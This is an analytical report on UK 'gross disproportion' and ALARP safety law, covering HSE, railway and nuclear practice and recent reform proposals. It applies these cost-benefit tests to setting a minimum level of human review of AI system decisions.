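HSE expects a dutyholder to spend more on the same reduction in risk when the people affected already face a higher risk. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in a million for each of 100,000 members of the public. At HSE's current value for preventing a death, the benefit is £226,400 a year. If these people face a risk close to 1 in 10,000, the upper limit for the public, the dutyholder would have to spend up to £2.26 million a year under a factor of 10. If their risk is 1 in 500,000, the dutyholder would have to spend no more than about £453,000 a year under a factor of 2.

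One of HSE's reasons is that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each. This explains a higher factor for disasters, but not for a single worker in a dangerous job. There, a rising factor fits the tolerability framework, because it avoids a sudden jump at the upper limit, where cost normally stops being a defence. (Whether any factor above one is justified is a separate question.)

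HSE has not settled how fast the disproportion factor, D, should rise with risk. If D is 2 at a yearly risk of 1 in a million and 10 at 1 in 10,000, its value for a member of the public with a risk of 1 in 100,000 depends on how it rises between those points. A linear rise gives about 2.7, while a rise by an equal amount each time the risk doubles gives 6. Both readings fit the published figures, but the second would require more than twice as much spending.

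### Goose's formula

Martin Goose, an HSE specialist in process safety, published a way to calculate D for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Goose (2006), in *Gross disproportion, step by step*, starts from the site's FN curve, a graph of how often accidents that kill N or more people are likely to happen. The analysis behind the curve supplies four inputs:

- F, the expected number of accidents per year
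- E, the expected number of deaths per year
- Nmax, the number of deaths in the worst accident
- Nav, the average number of deaths per accident, which is E ÷ F

Goose turns these into three scores. Each is a base-10 logarithm, which goes up by one when the quantity inside it grows tenfold:

- how bad = log(Nav)
- how risky = log(100,000 × E)
- how variable = log(Nmax ÷ Nav)

Any score below one becomes one. The factor is then

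D = 3 + (how bad × how risky × how variable),

so it can never be less than 4.

One of Goose's examples is a plant with two 80-tonne chlorine tanks. It can expect 0.00262 accidents and 0.00659 deaths a year, so the average accident kills 2.52 people. The worst would kill 4,515. The score for the average accident is the logarithm of 2.52, which is 0.4 but is increased to 1. The other two scores are 2.8 and 3.3. Multiplying the three scores and adding 3 gives 12.2, which Goose would round to 12. At HSE's current value, preventing all of the expected deaths is worth about £14,900 a year, so the operator might have to spend up to 12 times that, or about £179,000 a year.

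Goose also tried two other versions of the formula. One replaces the logarithms with scores of 1, 2 or 3, and gives 12 for this plant. The other multiplies each logarithm by four-thirds, and gives 19.3. Goose preferred the first set of scores partly because it produces fewer factors above 10, which fits the existing guidance better, so the formula can't independently support the rules of thumb. Goose offered it as a workable method for practitioners and did not claim any underlying scientific truth for it.

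The formula would also give odd results for most AI systems. If a system's errors kill one patient at a time, "how bad" and "how variable" are both 1, and D depends only on the expected number of deaths. A system with one expected death a year gets a factor of 8. A system used on ten times as many patients gets a factor of 9, although each patient's risk is the same. If the Sizewell B factors for the public followed individual risk alone, they would be equal for the two systems. Goose designed the formula for explosions and gas clouds, so an organisation would need a good reason to use it for single errors.

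### What counts as a cost

Accounting choices can matter as much as the disproportion factor. HSE lets a dutyholder count only the costs it bears itself, and only for a precaution that is fit for purpose, without "gold plating". The dutyholder can count output it loses for good, but if the precaution only delays output, it can count little more than the interest on the late income and any extra running costs. If human review delayed a company's sales decisions by a day, most of the income would arrive a day late instead of disappearing, so the company could not count all of it as a loss.

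Savings have to come off the cost. The alternative is to add them to the benefit, which sounds equivalent but changes the result because D multiplies everything on the benefit side. Suppose a precaution costs £500,000, saves £200,000 in repairs and prevents £100,000 worth of harm. Subtracting the savings from the cost gives

(500,000 − 200,000) ÷ 100,000 = 3.

Adding them to the benefit gives

500,000 ÷ (100,000 + 200,000) = 1.7.

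With a factor of 2, the dutyholder may refuse the precaution on the first calculation but not on the second. Arup found that Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, used the second calculation in its level-crossing tool, while the industry's guidance used the first. Network Rail has since developed a new tool that is closer to the guidance.

HSE's estimate of the benefit includes avoided injuries, illness and emergency-service costs as well as avoided deaths. In its chemical-plant example, adding 340 possible injuries to the deaths raises the benefit from £6,684 to £9,283. HSE multiplies this by 10 and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

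A precaution can also create new risks, and the dutyholder subtracts these from the benefit. In HID's example, a site replaces a large storage tank with drums, which makes the neighbours safer but puts the workers who change the drums in more danger. Similarly, if human review of an AI system's decisions makes hospital patients wait longer for treatment, the harm from waiting reduces the benefit of the review.

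### Discounting and uncertainty

Discounting gives less weight to money and harm further in the future. HSE's checklist sets a discount rate of at least 3.5% a year for costs and at most 1.5% for health and safety benefits. The rate for benefits is lower because officials assume that people will value safety more as they grow richer. When HSE set these rates, it expected income per head to grow by about 2% a year, and it subtracted this from the Treasury's 3.5% to get 1.5%.

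The lower rate for benefits favours precautions whose costs continue for a long time. If a precaution costs the same amount and prevents the same amount of harm every year, discounting at these two rates lowers the ratio of cost to benefit by about 20% over 25 years, but only about 6% over five years. The choice of discount rate therefore matters little to an organisation that expects to replace its AI system within a few years. It matters more to a factory that pays for a guard now and benefits from it for decades, because discounting reduces the value of the later benefits but not the initial cost.

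Uncertainty about the inputs has a much larger effect. HSE warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more, and HID says accident frequencies could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Dutyholders should therefore vary their assumptions to see whether the answer changes. HSE does not accept a narrow result as a compelling reason to refuse a measure unless the dutyholder has already used the most cautious value. For example, if D is 10 and the calculated ratio is 20, an error of a factor of three in the inputs could mean that the true ratio is below 7.

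The detection rate is likely to be the least certain input for human review. If an organisation doesn't know whether its reviewers catch 20% or 60% of the wrong decisions they see, its estimate of the benefit could vary by a factor of three. To justify refusing the reviews, it would have to show that they cost too much even if reviewers catch 60%.

### One machine or all of them

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates safety on Britain's railways, says in *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2022) that the dutyholder must apply the test to the individual activity that could cause harm. If a precaution for one piece of equipment has a proportionate cost, the dutyholder should take it. Having many similar pieces, and so a high total cost, doesn't justify refusing.

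If all the equipment were identical, correctly totalling the costs and benefits would not change their ratio. The rule matters when someone compares the total cost with the harm from a single accident, or when a few items are much more dangerous than the average. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and a guard costs £2,000 for each. A guard would prevent £3,000 worth of harm on each of 50 old machines and £50 worth on each of the other 950. The total cost is £2 million and the total benefit is £197,500, a ratio of about 10. With a factor of 3, the company could refuse to fit any guards. Taken separately, the old machines have a ratio of 0.7, so the company must fit guards to those 50 and may leave the rest. The Coal Board lost in *Edwards* on the same point.

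This rule is in some tension with a factor that depends on the size of the hazard. Goose's formula gives about 12 for the whole chlorine plant but less than 5 for some sections of its pipework. An operator could therefore lower the factor by dividing the plant into small enough parts. To avoid this, a dutyholder could measure the cost and benefit for the individual part but base D on the total risk to the people exposed.

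### How the railways treat "gross"

The railway industry reads *Edwards* differently. Its safety body, the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), published *Taking Safe Decisions* in 2008 after consulting the industry. In *Railway industry guidance on managing risks*, Jack (2017), a director of RSSB, explains that the railway values the safety benefit at the VPF without multiplying it. If the cost exceeds the benefit, managers use professional judgement to decide whether the disproportion is gross. They consider how uncertain the estimates are and how widely the possible consequences vary.

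On this reading, Lord Justice Asquith used the word "gross" because accidents are hard to predict. The margin in favour of safety should therefore be wide for train collisions, which are rare and may kill anything from nobody to dozens of people, and narrow for frequent minor accidents, on which the industry has plenty of data. RSSB also rejects the idea that the margin should depend on how much danger people already face. Managers can use a high individual risk to decide where to look for precautions first, but the test for each precaution stays the same.

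RSSB and HSE also disagree about whether the public is especially averse to accidents with many victims. HSE assumes that it is. Research for RSSB found that people did not put a higher value on preventing a multiple-fatality accident than on preventing the same number of single deaths, or on preventing deaths that inspire dread, such as deaths in a fire. RSSB concluded that public alarm after a disaster is a matter for the government. In 1999, for instance, ministers required train protection equipment that a cost-benefit analysis did not support as necessary under ALARP.

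The railway's reading is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but Asquith's words don't clearly support it. He compared the size of the risk with the size of the sacrifice, and the passage lawyers quote doesn't mention how good the estimates are. Leaving the margin to judgement also makes decisions harder to predict. In its 2025 review for ORR and Network Rail, Arup found that Network Rail had no clear view of which factor to use, except at level crossings.

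The regulator has nevertheless moved towards the industry's position. It removed the rule-of-thumb multipliers from its guidance in ORR's *Internal Guidance on Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA)* (2008). Two ORR directors, Godfrey and Hines (2025), announced in *ORR's review of approaches to assessing the costs and benefits* that ORR had withdrawn that guidance so that the industry could rely on RSSB's. Their *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2026) reports how Network Rail used its new tool. Network Rail accepted recommendations on managing trackside vegetation after two accidents because the safety benefit outweighed the cost, so those precautions would have passed with a factor of one. It refused to alter existing train protection equipment after a collision near Salisbury, partly because the change would not have dealt with the poor grip between wheels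 and rails that investigators had identified.

For many AI decisions, the two approaches may give similar results. A system that makes thousands of similar decisions a year can produce good data on its errors, so the railway's margin for uncertainty would be small. If each person's risk is also low, HSE's factor would be about 2. The approaches would differ most for a system that has good error data but whose errors put particular people in serious danger. HSE's factor could then rise to 10 or more, while the railway's margin would stay small.

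### What the calculation can't decide

A cost-benefit analysis alone can't show that a risk is ALARP. HSE won't let a dutyholder use one to avoid a statutory duty, defend an intolerable risk or justify doing less than relevant good practice. These limits apply when deciding whether to add a precaution, and removing an existing one is harder to justify.

The limits make the test favour taking precautions. If the ratio is 2 or less, HID's inspectors expect the dutyholder to take the precaution even when the risk is already low. If the ratio is above D, the dutyholder may still have to take it, because inspectors may doubt the estimates or find that good practice requires the precaution. HID also expects dutyholders to adopt new safety technology unless they can show gross disproportion "unequivocally". Its inspectors apply the precautionary principle where serious harm is plausible and the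 science is too uncertain for a calculation to rule a precaution out.

Rushton estimated that cost-benefit analysis supported perhaps one in ten plausible precautions in the chemical industry. He thought the analysis had brought only a limited improvement in safety, if any, and might be more useful for helping engineers explain their judgement to the managers who approve the spending.

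## Is there a good reason to spend more on safety than the benefit is worth?

Many economists would object to a disproportion factor above one because the extra money could save more lives elsewhere. As Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) explain in *ALARP*, ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a safety improvement only if it costs no more than the benefit is worth, but the ALARP principle, as some regulators read it, can require a dutyholder to spend much more.

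Suppose a hospital group has £10 million, and a disproportion factor of 5 requires it to spend the money on a precaution that prevents one death. If other measures would prevent one death for every £2 million, the same money could have prevented five deaths. The four extra deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients the other measures would have saved.

The objection is weaker when a private company pays, because money it saved by refusing a precaution would probably go to shareholders or customers, not to other safety measures. But spending more than the benefit is worth still leaves somebody worse off. Suppose a precaution prevents one death a year among 100,000 customers. HSE's value of £2.264 million for that benefit comes to about £23 per customer, and a factor of 3 could oblige the company to spend £68 per customer. If it raised prices to match, customers would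 pay three times what the extra safety is worth to them.

Uneven factors can also reduce the number of deaths prevented for the same money. If one industry applies a factor of 10 and another a factor of 1, the first may pay £22.6 million to prevent a death while the second refuses to pay £2.3 million. Moving money from the first to the second could prevent up to ten times as many deaths.

Supporters of a factor above one have several replies, but most of them are better reasons to correct the estimates of cost and benefit than to multiply the result.

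### Uncertain estimates

An estimate of a precaution's benefit can be too high as well as too low, so uncertainty doesn't justify spending more than the average benefit. If a precaution is equally likely to prevent £100,000 or £300,000 worth of harm, its average benefit is £200,000. The railway industry nevertheless argues for a margin above the estimated benefit because accidents are hard to predict.

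Uncertainty raises the expected benefit above the best estimate when the true figure could be much further above that estimate than below it. Suppose an analyst's best estimate of a benefit is £200,000, but the true figure is equally likely to be a tenth of that, the same or ten times as much. The average of £20,000, £200,000 and £2 million is £740,000. A precaution that costs £500,000 fails an ordinary cost-benefit test at the best estimate but passes at the average. Using the average has the same effect as applying a disproportion factor of 3.7 to the best estimate.

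This is a correction to the benefit, and its size depends on the evidence. It shrinks as the organisation collects data. A fixed factor of 3.7 would still apply after the organisation knew the benefit precisely, and it would be too small for some hazards and too large for others.

If an organisation thinks its human reviewers are equally likely to catch 20% or 60% of the wrong decisions they see, it should use the average, 40%, to calculate the expected benefit of review. If a trial would reveal the true detection rate, the calculation should also include the benefit of the trial, which would help the organisation avoid paying for reviews that aren't worth the money or cancelling valuable ones.

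Applying a disproportion factor to estimates that are already cautious can count the same doubt several times. Suppose an inspector asks an operator to assume a benefit three times its average estimate, doubles the value of a death because the hazard causes cancer, and then applies a factor of 10. The operator might have to spend up to 60 times the benefit it originally calculated.

### Harms missing from the calculation

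A calculation that counts only deaths undervalues a precaution that also prevents injuries, investigations and disruption. Multiplying the benefit by a factor above one could make up for leaving these out, but the right factor would differ from case to case. If a precaution prevents £100,000 worth of deaths and £150,000 worth of injuries, applying a factor of 2.5 to the deaths gives the right total. If another precaution prevents the same deaths but no injuries, the same factor overstates its benefit by £150,000.

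Estimating the missing harms and adding them is more accurate. In HSE's chemical-plant example, counting injuries had the same effect as a factor of about 1.4, far below the factor of 10 that HSE then applied.

The value of a prevented death may also be too low. An organisation that finds Thomas's criticism of the British survey persuasive should use a higher value, and say so. If it keeps the official value and raises the disproportion factor instead, readers can't tell whether it has doubts about the survey or some other reason for extra caution.

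Calculations can also leave out harms from the precaution. Fingleton, who led the British government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, argues that nuclear safety rules can delay power stations that would replace gas. By his figures, one reactor at Hinkley Point C would generate about 12 terawatt hours a year and could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions, along with some of the damage to health from burning gas. A factor that multiplies only the safety measure's benefit makes this omission worse.

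### People who bear the risk without sharing the gain

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. If a company saves £1 million by leaving out a precaution and its neighbours bear extra risk valued at £900,000, the analysis shows a net gain of £100,000, but the neighbours are worse off unless the company compensates them.

The neighbours' position also affects how to value the risk. The British figure comes mainly from what people would pay for safety. But if the neighbours have a right not to be put in danger, the company should arguably have to consider how much they would accept to give up that right. The two amounts can differ a lot. In the 1997 interviews behind the British figure, people wanted on average more than six times as much in compensation for a road injury as they would pay to cure it.

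This is the best argument for giving extra weight to safety, because it would still hold if the estimates of cost and risk were better. It supports either a higher money value for risks that someone imposes on others or a multiplier that applies only to those risks. It doesn't establish that the multiplier should be six. People may exaggerate the compensation they want in a survey, and their answers about a definite injury may be a poor guide to how they value a tiny risk.

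The Sizewell B factors fit this argument only partly. They give more weight to members of the public at high risk than to workers, who at least receive wages. But members of the public at low risk get a much smaller factor, even though they may gain as little from the power station as those at high risk.

Whether the argument applies to an AI system depends on who benefits from the system. If a hospital uses the savings from automation to treat the same group of patients sooner, the people who bear the risk also share the gain. If an insurer uses an AI system to refuse urgent treatment and keeps the savings, the case for a multiplier is much stronger.

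A fairness argument also supports a factor that rises with individual risk. Someone may think it more important to protect a person who already faces a high risk than to give the same protection to someone who is fairly safe. HSE quotes a judge's remark that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows, but this doesn't necessarily require a higher factor. A precaution that removes a large risk has a large benefit, so cost would matter less even with a factor of one.

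### Overstated costs

A company that wants to avoid a precaution has a reason to exaggerate its cost, and the regulator may find the exaggeration hard to detect. Suppose a precaution costs £150,000 and prevents £200,000 worth of harm, but the company claims it would cost £450,000. With a disproportion factor of 1, the company could refuse. With a factor of 3, it would have to spend up to £600,000, so it would have to take the precaution despite the false estimate.

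But an honest company whose costs really are £450,000 would face the same requirement. And once companies know that the factor is 3, a dishonest one can still avoid the requirement by claiming a cost above £600,000. Checking invoices, getting independent quotes and punishing false claims would be fairer. A factor may still be a tolerable substitute where the regulator can't afford those checks.

Fingleton found that nuclear companies often accept an expensive safety measure because they expect arguing with the regulator to take more effort. Much of the industry also has little competition, which weakens the incentive to save. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for less demanding earthquake protection on a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

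Estimates for human review are more likely to undervalue it, because an organisation that bought an AI system to reduce its wage bill has a reason to overstate the cost of reviewers and understate the number of mistakes they would catch. Auditing both figures would address this bias more directly than a multiplier, which corrects only for as much bias as the regulator expected.

### Aversion to disasters

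HSE also cites society's aversion to accidents with many victims, but the railway industry's research did not find this aversion. Even if it exists, it would justify extra weight only for deaths in large accidents, but HSE's factor rises with the risk to each individual. The factor could therefore be low for a plant that could kill thousands of people but almost certainly won't, because the risk to each neighbour is small.

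Disasters can also cause losses beyond the deaths, for example by forcing people to leave their homes or leading governments to close similar plants. The analyst should estimate these losses and include them in the benefit of prevention. None of this supports a higher disproportion factor for an AI system whose mistakes harm one patient at a time.

### *Baker v Quantum Clothing*

The legal basis for the factor is also in dispute. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court decided the case of Mrs Baker, who had lost some of her hearing after working in a Nottinghamshire clothing factory. The noise there was between 85 and 90 decibels from 1971 to 1989, and a 1972 government code of practice recommended a limit of 90. One of her claims relied on section 29(1) of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase also used in the 1974 Act.

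Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, criticised the *Edwards* test of gross disproportion as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" (quoted in Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*), meaning that judges had added words to the statute. He reasoned that Parliament had required the employer only to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable.

The employers won by three votes to two. According to O'Leary's *Factory fit*, an article for lawyers, the majority thought there must be a disproportion between the risk and the measures needed to reduce it, but not necessarily a gross one. The two dissenting justices, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, thought it must be gross. On the majority's approach, an employer might be able to refuse a £150,000 precaution that prevents £100,000 worth of harm, even though *Edwards* may well require that precaution.

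It is unclear whether later courts must follow Lord Mance's remark. In English law, they must follow the reasoning on which a higher court's decision depended, but its other comments are only persuasive. The official summary, the UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), explains the result without mentioning gross disproportion. The majority held that employers should judge safety by the knowledge and standards of the time, and that an average employer could rely on the 1972 code until the late 1980s. If that was enough to decide the case, the remark was not essential to the decision.

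On the other hand, the remark comes from the lead judgment of a higher court than the Court of Appeal, which decided *Edwards*. Lord Saville agreed with both Lord Mance's judgment and Lord Dyson's separate one. Fingleton reports disagreement over whether the remark is binding. He also points to an early case in which the court asked only whether the precautions were "disproportionate" to the risk, so the case law was inconsistent before *Baker*.

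The remark probably isn't binding, but it gives a defendant a respectable argument. HSE still quotes *Edwards* as the definition of "reasonably practicable", so an organisation that based its safety spending on *Baker* would be taking a legal risk.

### The Taskforce's case against ALARP

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by John Fingleton, took up Lord Mance's criticism in November 2025. The government had asked it how to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without compromising safety. Its report argues that ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet, pushing risks ever lower even when the benefit is negligible.

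His main example is a radiation target set by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator. For each type of risk, ONR sets a "basic safety level" that new facilities should at least meet, and a lower "basic safety objective", below which its inspectors won't normally press for further improvements. For a member of the public living near a nuclear site, the objective is a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year.

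ONR derived this figure from HSE's "broadly acceptable" risk of death, 1 in a million a year, and the linear no-threshold (LNT) model of radiation. LNT assumes that every dose carries some risk of cancer, however small, and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. It puts the risk of a fatal cancer at 5% per sievert, or 0.005% per millisievert. The target dose is therefore

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv.

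Fingleton considers the yearly target of 0.02 mSv far too strict. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv, four times the yearly target. The legal limit for the public is 1 mSv a year, and operators in Canada and Japan typically plan for 0.1 to 0.3 mSv.

The comparison with natural radiation is less persuasive than it looks. Under LNT, 2.7 mSv carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is above the level HSE calls unacceptable for an industry to impose on the public. Either LNT overstates the danger of small doses, or the amount of radiation people can't avoid is a poor guide to how much more a company may add. Other countries' planning levels are a more useful comparison because they also apply to doses that operators impose.

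Supporters of the target reply that its only purpose is to help inspectors decide when to stop asking for improvements, and that nobody has to reach it if doing so isn't reasonably practicable. Fingleton answers that companies and inspectors treat it as a requirement. He also notes that the dose objectives in ONR's principles were lowered in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because scientists had found radiation more dangerous. This is good evidence of a ratchet, since companies that reduced their doses helped to create a stricter standard.

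Two of his case studies concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. Its pool for used fuel was on the operating deck, as is usual for boiling water reactors. Some inspectors objected. They cited as good practice a rule that limited lifts to 30 centimetres at Sizewell B, which is a different kind of reactor. Their suggested alternatives included a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after a long and expensive argument.

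In the other case, the designers added expensive air filters, which reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that is the public limit of 1 mSv, then under LNT each person's risk falls by 1 in 200 million a year. Even if 100,000 people received the full reduction, the filters would prevent one death every 2,000 years. At HSE's value for a death, doubled for cancer, this is worth about £2,300 a year. With a factor of 10, the most the operator would be required to spend is about £23,000 a year.

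A factor of 10 is therefore unlikely to explain why the designers added the filters. Fingleton reports that most nuclear ALARP assessments rely on qualitative arguments and companies rarely use cost-benefit analysis. In these cases, a proper calculation, even with a high factor, might have saved more money than abolishing the factor. His evidence supports his call for more calculation more strongly than it supports his criticism of gross disproportion.

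### Recommendations 6 to 8

Fingleton made three recommendations about ALARP, all due by June 2026. Under Recommendation 6, the government would define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry, and ministers would direct regulators to treat a risk at or below the "broadly acceptable" level as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. At present, a dutyholder whose risk is below that level must still take any reasonably practicable precaution. Under Recommendation 7, regulators would revise their numerical targets to match the new definitions and stop treating guidance as fixed requirements.

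Recommendation 8 would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". The test would take account of the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost and difficulty of the precaution, and official guidance. Another factor would be whether the precaution might stop a desirable activity. This would be a considerable change, because dutyholders can't currently refuse a precaution on the ground that it would make a project unprofitable.

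The proposed test has no number or formula and doesn't rank the considerations. It could lower how much a dutyholder has to spend, but might also make that amount harder to predict. Nail, whose law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed essentially the same test to the Taskforce, expects important effects well beyond the nuclear industry. The 1974 Act covers hospitals and factories as well as reactors, so a general change to its wording would affect AI systems that create risks there.

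### The government's response

The UK government responded on 13 March 2026 in *Building our nuclear nation*. It agreed that the 0.02 mSv target was too conservative and promised an independent panel to define how the nuclear industry should use terms such as "broadly acceptable". It ruled out changes to LNT, the legal dose limits and the tolerability framework itself.

Fingleton wanted to replace the term "gross disproportion", but the government promised only to define it in legislation to help nuclear employers understand it. The government also promised that any change would maintain the protection of workers and the public. Maintaining that protection would be difficult if the definition cut the factor from 10 to 1 for people at high risk, because some precautions that dutyholders must now take would become optional.

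The response also states the test the wrong way round. Under *Edwards*, dutyholders must take a measure unless its *cost* is grossly disproportionate to its *benefit*. In the government's version, they must take it provided that the *benefit* is not grossly disproportionate to the *cost*. Read literally, this would excuse a company from spending £1,000 to prevent £1 million worth of harm, because the benefit is so much larger than the cost. This is presumably a drafting mistake, but in legislation it would exempt companies from the precautions that offer the most benefit for their cost.

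The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations by the end of September, as Wangmo reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). ONR did open a consultation on its revised Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance that contains the radiation targets, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

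| Promised step | Deadline | Position in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel's report on tolerable risk | June 2026 | Apparently unpublished; the risk definitions were over 90 days late by the end of September |
| Consultation on the meaning of gross disproportion | Summer 2026 | Apparently not yet open |
| Legal definition of gross disproportion | End of 2026 | Still to come |
| Revised Safety Assessment Principles | December 2026 | Consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September; final version still to come |

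ONR is supposed to base its revised targets on the panel's definitions, but it has apparently had to consult on the new principles without those definitions. If the panel reports late and recommends a different "broadly acceptable" level, ONR may have to revise the principles again.

Other parts of the reform have moved faster, though none of the following steps changes the *Edwards* test. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that in September ONR told the Chancellor it had published new guidance to make safety cases clearer and more proportionate, and had set up a group to resolve disagreements between regulators. On 30 September ONR announced a policy emphasising that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept and not a legal requirement. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger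 leadership* (2026), ONR's chief inspector wrote in his annual report, published on 8 October, that the regulator had begun implementing the Taskforce's recommendations.

### Objections to the reform

*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, argues that the reform could weaken protection even if the legal limits stay the same. Proportionality in nuclear law has traditionally operated within a very cautious system. If the government now treats caution as inefficiency, regulators may start from a lower standard when they decide what is proportionate.

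The chambers also worries about ONR's independence. It works at arm's length from ministers so that political and economic pressure doesn't influence safety decisions, but the government plans to give it a legal objective to support growth, climate and national security goals. A regulator with that objective might approve a weaker precaution because a stricter one would delay a project that ministers want.

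The chambers accepts that the present system is complicated and creates unnecessary costs, so its disagreement with Fingleton is partly about who should decide. He has a reasonable case that elected ministers, not inspectors, should judge how much risk society will accept in return for nuclear power. HSE itself wrote in 2001 that the government could properly weigh such wider benefits. This supports ministers setting the standard openly and in advance, but it doesn't justify pressing a regulator to be lenient with a particular project.

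### ALARA in the United States

The United States has been reviewing the related standard for radiation, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the country's civil nuclear safety regulator. Fingleton takes the order as a sign that the government intends to move away from both ALARA and the linear no-threshold (LNT) model of radiation risk.

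The NRC released its proposed rule changes on 1 July 2026 and kept LNT. Devanney, in *Reconsidering LNT*, quotes the NRC's conclusion that there is "insufficient evidence to refute the use of the LNT model". The NRC says scientists have not agreed on any dose below which the risk disappears. Devanney strongly disagrees with the conclusion because he thinks LNT ignores the body's ability to repair damaged DNA. He also complains that the NRC offered no data on radiation harm to support the model.

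Keeping the linear no-threshold (LNT) model makes it harder to justify abandoning the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Under LNT, a person who receives 1 mSv a year, the British legal limit for the public, has a 1 in 20,000 chance of developing a fatal cancer from each year's dose. An operator who only had to obey the limit could leave that risk in place even if a cheap shield would remove most of it. ALARA would require the shield, and could do so with a disproportion factor of one, which means the operator would never have to spend more than the benefit was worth.

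## How would these tests set a minimum amount of human review?

Human review is a precaution, so the ALARP test can set a minimum for it once an organisation has estimated what a review costs and how much harm it prevents. Estimating the harm prevented takes more work for a review than for a machine guard, because a review prevents harm only if the AI system has made a mistake and the reviewer notices it.

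### The rule for a single case

Consider one decision, such as an AI system's conclusion that a patient needs no further tests. The calculation uses six quantities:

- c, the cost of reviewing the case
- q, the chance that the AI system is wrong
- d, the detection rate
- H, the money value of the harm from an uncorrected error
- w, the chance that the system is right but the reviewer overturns its decision
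- K, the money value of the harm from overturning a correct decision

Without review, the expected harm is q × H. With review, an error does harm only if the reviewer misses it, which leaves q × (1 − d) × H. But the reviewer may also spoil a correct decision, which adds w × K. The benefit of review is the difference between the two:

q × H − [q × (1 − d) × H + w × K] = q × d × H − w × K.

From here on, F stands for the disproportion factor, because D is easy to confuse with d. The organisation must review the case unless

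c > F × (q × d × H − w × K).

The right-hand side is the break-even cost, the most that a review can cost before the test stops requiring it.

The last term can cancel the benefit. Suppose one decision in 500 is wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and each uncorrected error does £40,000 of harm. Review then prevents £48 of harm per case. If reviewers also overturn one correct decision in every 100, at a cost of £5,000 each in unnecessary treatment, they cause about £50 of harm per case. Multiplying this negative net benefit by a disproportion factor leaves it negative, so review would not be required however large the factor.

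Subtracting w × K follows HSE's rule that a new risk is deducted from a precaution's benefit if the risk arises from the same hazard. A wrongly overturned decision is the same kind of hazard as a wrong AI decision, so w × K belongs inside the brackets.

Human review raises overall accuracy only if reviewers are more accurate than the model on the cases they check. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) simulated reviewers checking the less certain predictions of a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. The model was right on about 93% of the days sent for review. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time therefore reduced overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

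To estimate d and w, an organisation has to record what its reviewers do. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends counting the errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept, the correct outputs they change and the cases they pass on unresolved. Many organisations could easily count the corrected errors, but counting the accepted ones requires somebody to check a sample of the reviewers' work.

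### From one case to a review floor

Rearranging the rule gives the error rate above which the test requires review. The organisation must review every case where

q ≥ (c ÷ F + w × K) ÷ (d × H).

The review floor is the share of cases that meet this condition. A higher disproportion factor lowers the threshold and brings more cases under review. So do cheaper reviews, better reviewers and errors that do more harm.

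The chance of error, q, is different from the chance that the patient is ill. For a system that estimates each patient's probability of disease, *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that an error-free manual review is the cheapest choice only when that probability is between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the system should automatically clear the patient, and above the upper one, it should automatically report disease. If reviews cost too much, the thresholds meet and no patient should get a review.

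The rule is well established when F is one. Yu and colleagues call their version standard and cite C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to decide. The disproportion factor comes from the literature on safety law. Combining the two to set a review floor is original to this report, as is the patient example below, and neither is official HSE guidance.

### The social optimum and the firm's choice

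Reviewing one more case changes the total cost to society by c − (q × d × H − w × K), which is the cost of the review minus its benefit. The total is therefore lowest if the organisation reviews every case where the benefit of review exceeds the cost and no others, which is the rule with F = 1. This holds only if c, H and K include the costs and harms to everyone, and if reviewing one case doesn't affect the others. A larger F requires some reviews that cost more than they are worth, unless one of the arguments for extra weight on safety applies.

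A firm that bears only part of the harm will review too little. If it pays for a quarter of H and w is zero, it compares c with a quarter of q × d × H, so it skips every review whose benefit to society is less than four times its cost, including many that society would want.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, firms that deploy unverified AI agents keep the gains while society bears much of the risk, so firms can profit more by skipping verification.

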